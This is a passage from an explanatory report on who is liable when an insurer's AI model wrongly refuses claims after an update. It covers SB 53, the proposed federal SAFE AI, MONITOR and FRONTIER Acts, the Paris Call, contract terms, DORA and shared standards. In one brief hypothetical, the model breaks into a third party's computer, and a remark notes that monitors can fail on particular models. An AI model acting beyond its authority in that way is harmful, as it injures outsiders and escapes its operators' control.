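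None of this applies to the 18 policyholders. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and $1 billion is about 14,000 times the value of their claims. An insurer that only uses other companies' models has no duties under the law, though it can read the published frameworks before choosing a supplier. New York and Illinois have followed California, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

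Older laws on insurance, discrimination and consumer protection govern the deployer's responsibility. In December 2023, state insurance regulators issued a model bulletin on AI, which many states have adopted. The regulators expect insurers' decisions to comply with the law whether the insurer or a vendor built the AI. They also expect insurers to investigate their vendors and, where appropriate, obtain audit rights. For the refused claims, this bulletin matters more than SB 53, although it has received much less attention.

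### Three federal bills and the Paris Call

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Testing | Effect on the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
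| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers of the most advanced models | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or outside use | It might recover some losses from a developer |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Independent organisations test; the government must approve each release | It could buy only approved models |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developers of the most advanced models | Independent organisations test, without binding federal safety standards | It would know more about each model |
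| Paris Call | Governments and companies that signed, voluntarily | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | It might receive earlier warnings |

These proposals concern individual models and the companies that train them. Hashim and colleagues do not describe any required test of several models working together, and neither did earlier work on the FRONTIER Act. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) observed that the June draft did not directly cover most deployers.

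The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the insurer's case, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would plainly apply if D broke into a plumber's computer. A wrong refusal is harder to classify, because D's developer would say that D only proposed it and the insurer acted by sending the letter. The draft's sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

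The White House may act sooner. A group there called the SI Force has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect make the administration's current approach permanent.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November, is broader and weaker. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control. All signatories promise to share information about serious incidents, including between AI companies, and to publish evaluation results in a standard format. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six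 governments and ten companies, and describes the list as still open. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and the French safety group CeSIA objects that the text lacks enforcement power.

The signatories also affirm that everyone involved is responsible "based on their role", and governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but they don't assign the roles. The promise that companies will share information about incidents with each other would be more useful to an insurer that uses models from four developers, because no service yet passes a flaw report from one developer to the others.

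### What contracts can secure

Since public law mostly stops at the developer, the insurer has to get the rest by contract.

| Term | What it would have changed | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of updates | The insurer could have retested D before Monday | Useless if nobody has time to retest |
| Version pinning (the right to stay on one version) | D would still have read "flood" correctly | Lasts only until the developer retires the version |
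| Logs | Staff could have found all 400 decisions in an hour | The developer may withhold reasoning text |
| Audit rights | An auditor could have checked how the host labels versions | Often stop at the integrator |
| Incident notice | Another customer's complaint could have served as a warning | The supplier decides what counts as an incident |
| Exit terms | The insurer could have left D without losing its records | Does nothing for decisions already made |

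Version pinning would have prevented this failure, but, as Facchini found, contracts don't guarantee it. Pinning also leaves the old version's faults in place.

Buying through an integrator adds another gap in responsibility. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing*, written by a law firm for integrators' customers, warns that an integrator often depends on models it doesn't control. The integrator may guarantee its own software but refuse to guarantee that the models inside it comply with the law, and may disclaim their errors. The customer's audit rights often don't extend to the models' developers. The firm suggests that customers at least get the integrator to promise to try to enforce its own audit rights, or to pass on whatever reports the developers make available. In the insurer's case, such an integrator would be responsible for the code that sent claims to D but not for what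 D did with them.

Limits on liability can make even a strong legal claim nearly worthless. Suppliers commonly cap what they owe at a year's fees. If D handles 5% of the insurer's 52,000 claims a year, at the six cents per claim used earlier, its annual fees are $156. Rechecking all 400 of D's decisions would take 100 hours and cost $6,000, before any interest, penalties or legal fees. Under the cap, the insurer would recover about a fortieth of that. Fallback models are cheap because they handle few claims, so a cap based on fees gives the insurer little protection against their errors, which is where it needs protection most. The insurer should ask for a cap set at a fixed sum instead.

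A customer that spends $156 a year can't expect a developer to rewrite its terms. An integrator with hundreds of customers has a better chance of negotiating them, and so does a government. In April 2025, the White House told US agencies in memo M-25-22 to write contracts that keep them from depending on one vendor, including terms for moving their data elsewhere. Even a large customer can't always get the terms it wants, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses showed.

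### The rules banks follow

In finance, regulators don't leave such terms to bargaining. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks and to all but the smallest insurers, so it would cover the home insurer if the insurer operated in the EU. Under DORA, a financial company remains fully responsible for its obligations when it relies on an outside technology supplier. It must keep a register of these suppliers and check whether it depends too much on any of them. The home insurer would check, for example, whether B and D run on the same cloud.

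The law also dictates much of the contract. If a service supports a critical or important function, which paying claims probably is, the contract must include:

- measurable service levels
- notice of developments that could seriously affect the service
- help during incidents
- rights to inspect and audit the supplier
- an exit plan with a transition period

These overlap heavily with the terms in the table above, but a supplier can't refuse them and still sell to European financial companies for these purposes. A rule that applies to all customers of one kind gives the smallest of them bargaining power they wouldn't have alone.

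DORA fits AI models imperfectly because it was written with outages, cyberattacks and lost data in mind. D was available throughout those two days, nobody attacked it, and every record was intact. An update that changes how a model reads a word may not count as a development that seriously affects the service, and wrong refusals may not count as an incident. The insurer could fix this by defining the service level as a share of correct decisions on a fixed set of claims, if a supplier would agree.

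European regulators can also supervise the most important technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none whose main business is training AI models. Regulators can therefore examine the computers that run D more easily than they can examine the company that changed it.

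American bank regulators took a similar position in guidance issued in 2023. They told banks that using a third party doesn't reduce a bank's own responsibility, but they left more of the contract's wording to the banks.

### Common standards and the objection to them

Technical standards could supply the detail that these laws omit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published an *AI Controls Matrix* in 2025 with 243 control objectives in 18 areas. It assigns the objectives to roles, including the cloud provider, the model provider, the company that connects models and services, the application provider and the customer. Before signing, an integrator and an insurer could go through the list and find the controls that each had assumed the other would handle. In the hard case, one of those controls would have been checking D's version before sending it claims.

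The matrix works less well as proof, because a supplier can have a control that doesn't work on a particular model, as the earlier tests of filters and monitors showed. The insurer's four model providers may also answer the same question differently.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a post the UK's AISI published on 12 October 2026, addresses a different part of the problem. It gives AISI's view of the challenges facing the organisations that build the most advanced AI. Better practice at those organisations would reduce the number of bad updates, but an insurer would still need to know what to do when one arrives on a Sunday night.

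Common rules can preserve poor methods. A law that had fixed the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, for example, would have preserved its weaknesses. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers of AI, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "[t]rying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He would rather have verifiers compete and be accountable for real outcomes. But competition alone doesn't remove verifiers' incentive to be lenient.

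A better approach is to set the duty without prescribing the method. A regulator could require every insurer to know how often each model version in use decides claims wrongly, and to tell policyholders when it finds a mistake. Both requirements would still apply if someone invented a better test. Requirements for notice periods, logs and a named person who must answer complaints also go out of date slowly. Detailed tests belong in standards that experts can revise quickly.

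Common rules can also favour large companies, because complying costs a small company almost as much as a large one. The labour for the insurer's nine-week validation costs 76 cents per claim when spread over 52,000 claims a year. For an insurer with 5,200 claims, it would cost $7.56 per claim, and the cost recurs each time an insurer replaces a model.

Legislators have favored lighter duties for small developers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies above its revenue threshold, and the original FRONTIER Act scaled duties to a developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. This approach works badly for deployers, because a wrongly refused insurance claim harms the claimant as much when the insurer is small.

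Small insurers could share the work instead. Rechecking past claims takes 400 of the 655 hours of validation. If 50 insurers with similar policies pooled that part, each would spend 8 hours on it and 255 on its own trials, and the cost for the smaller insurer would fall to about $3 per claim. The insurers would first have to remove personal details, and a misreading of "flood" in the shared answers would spread to all 50.
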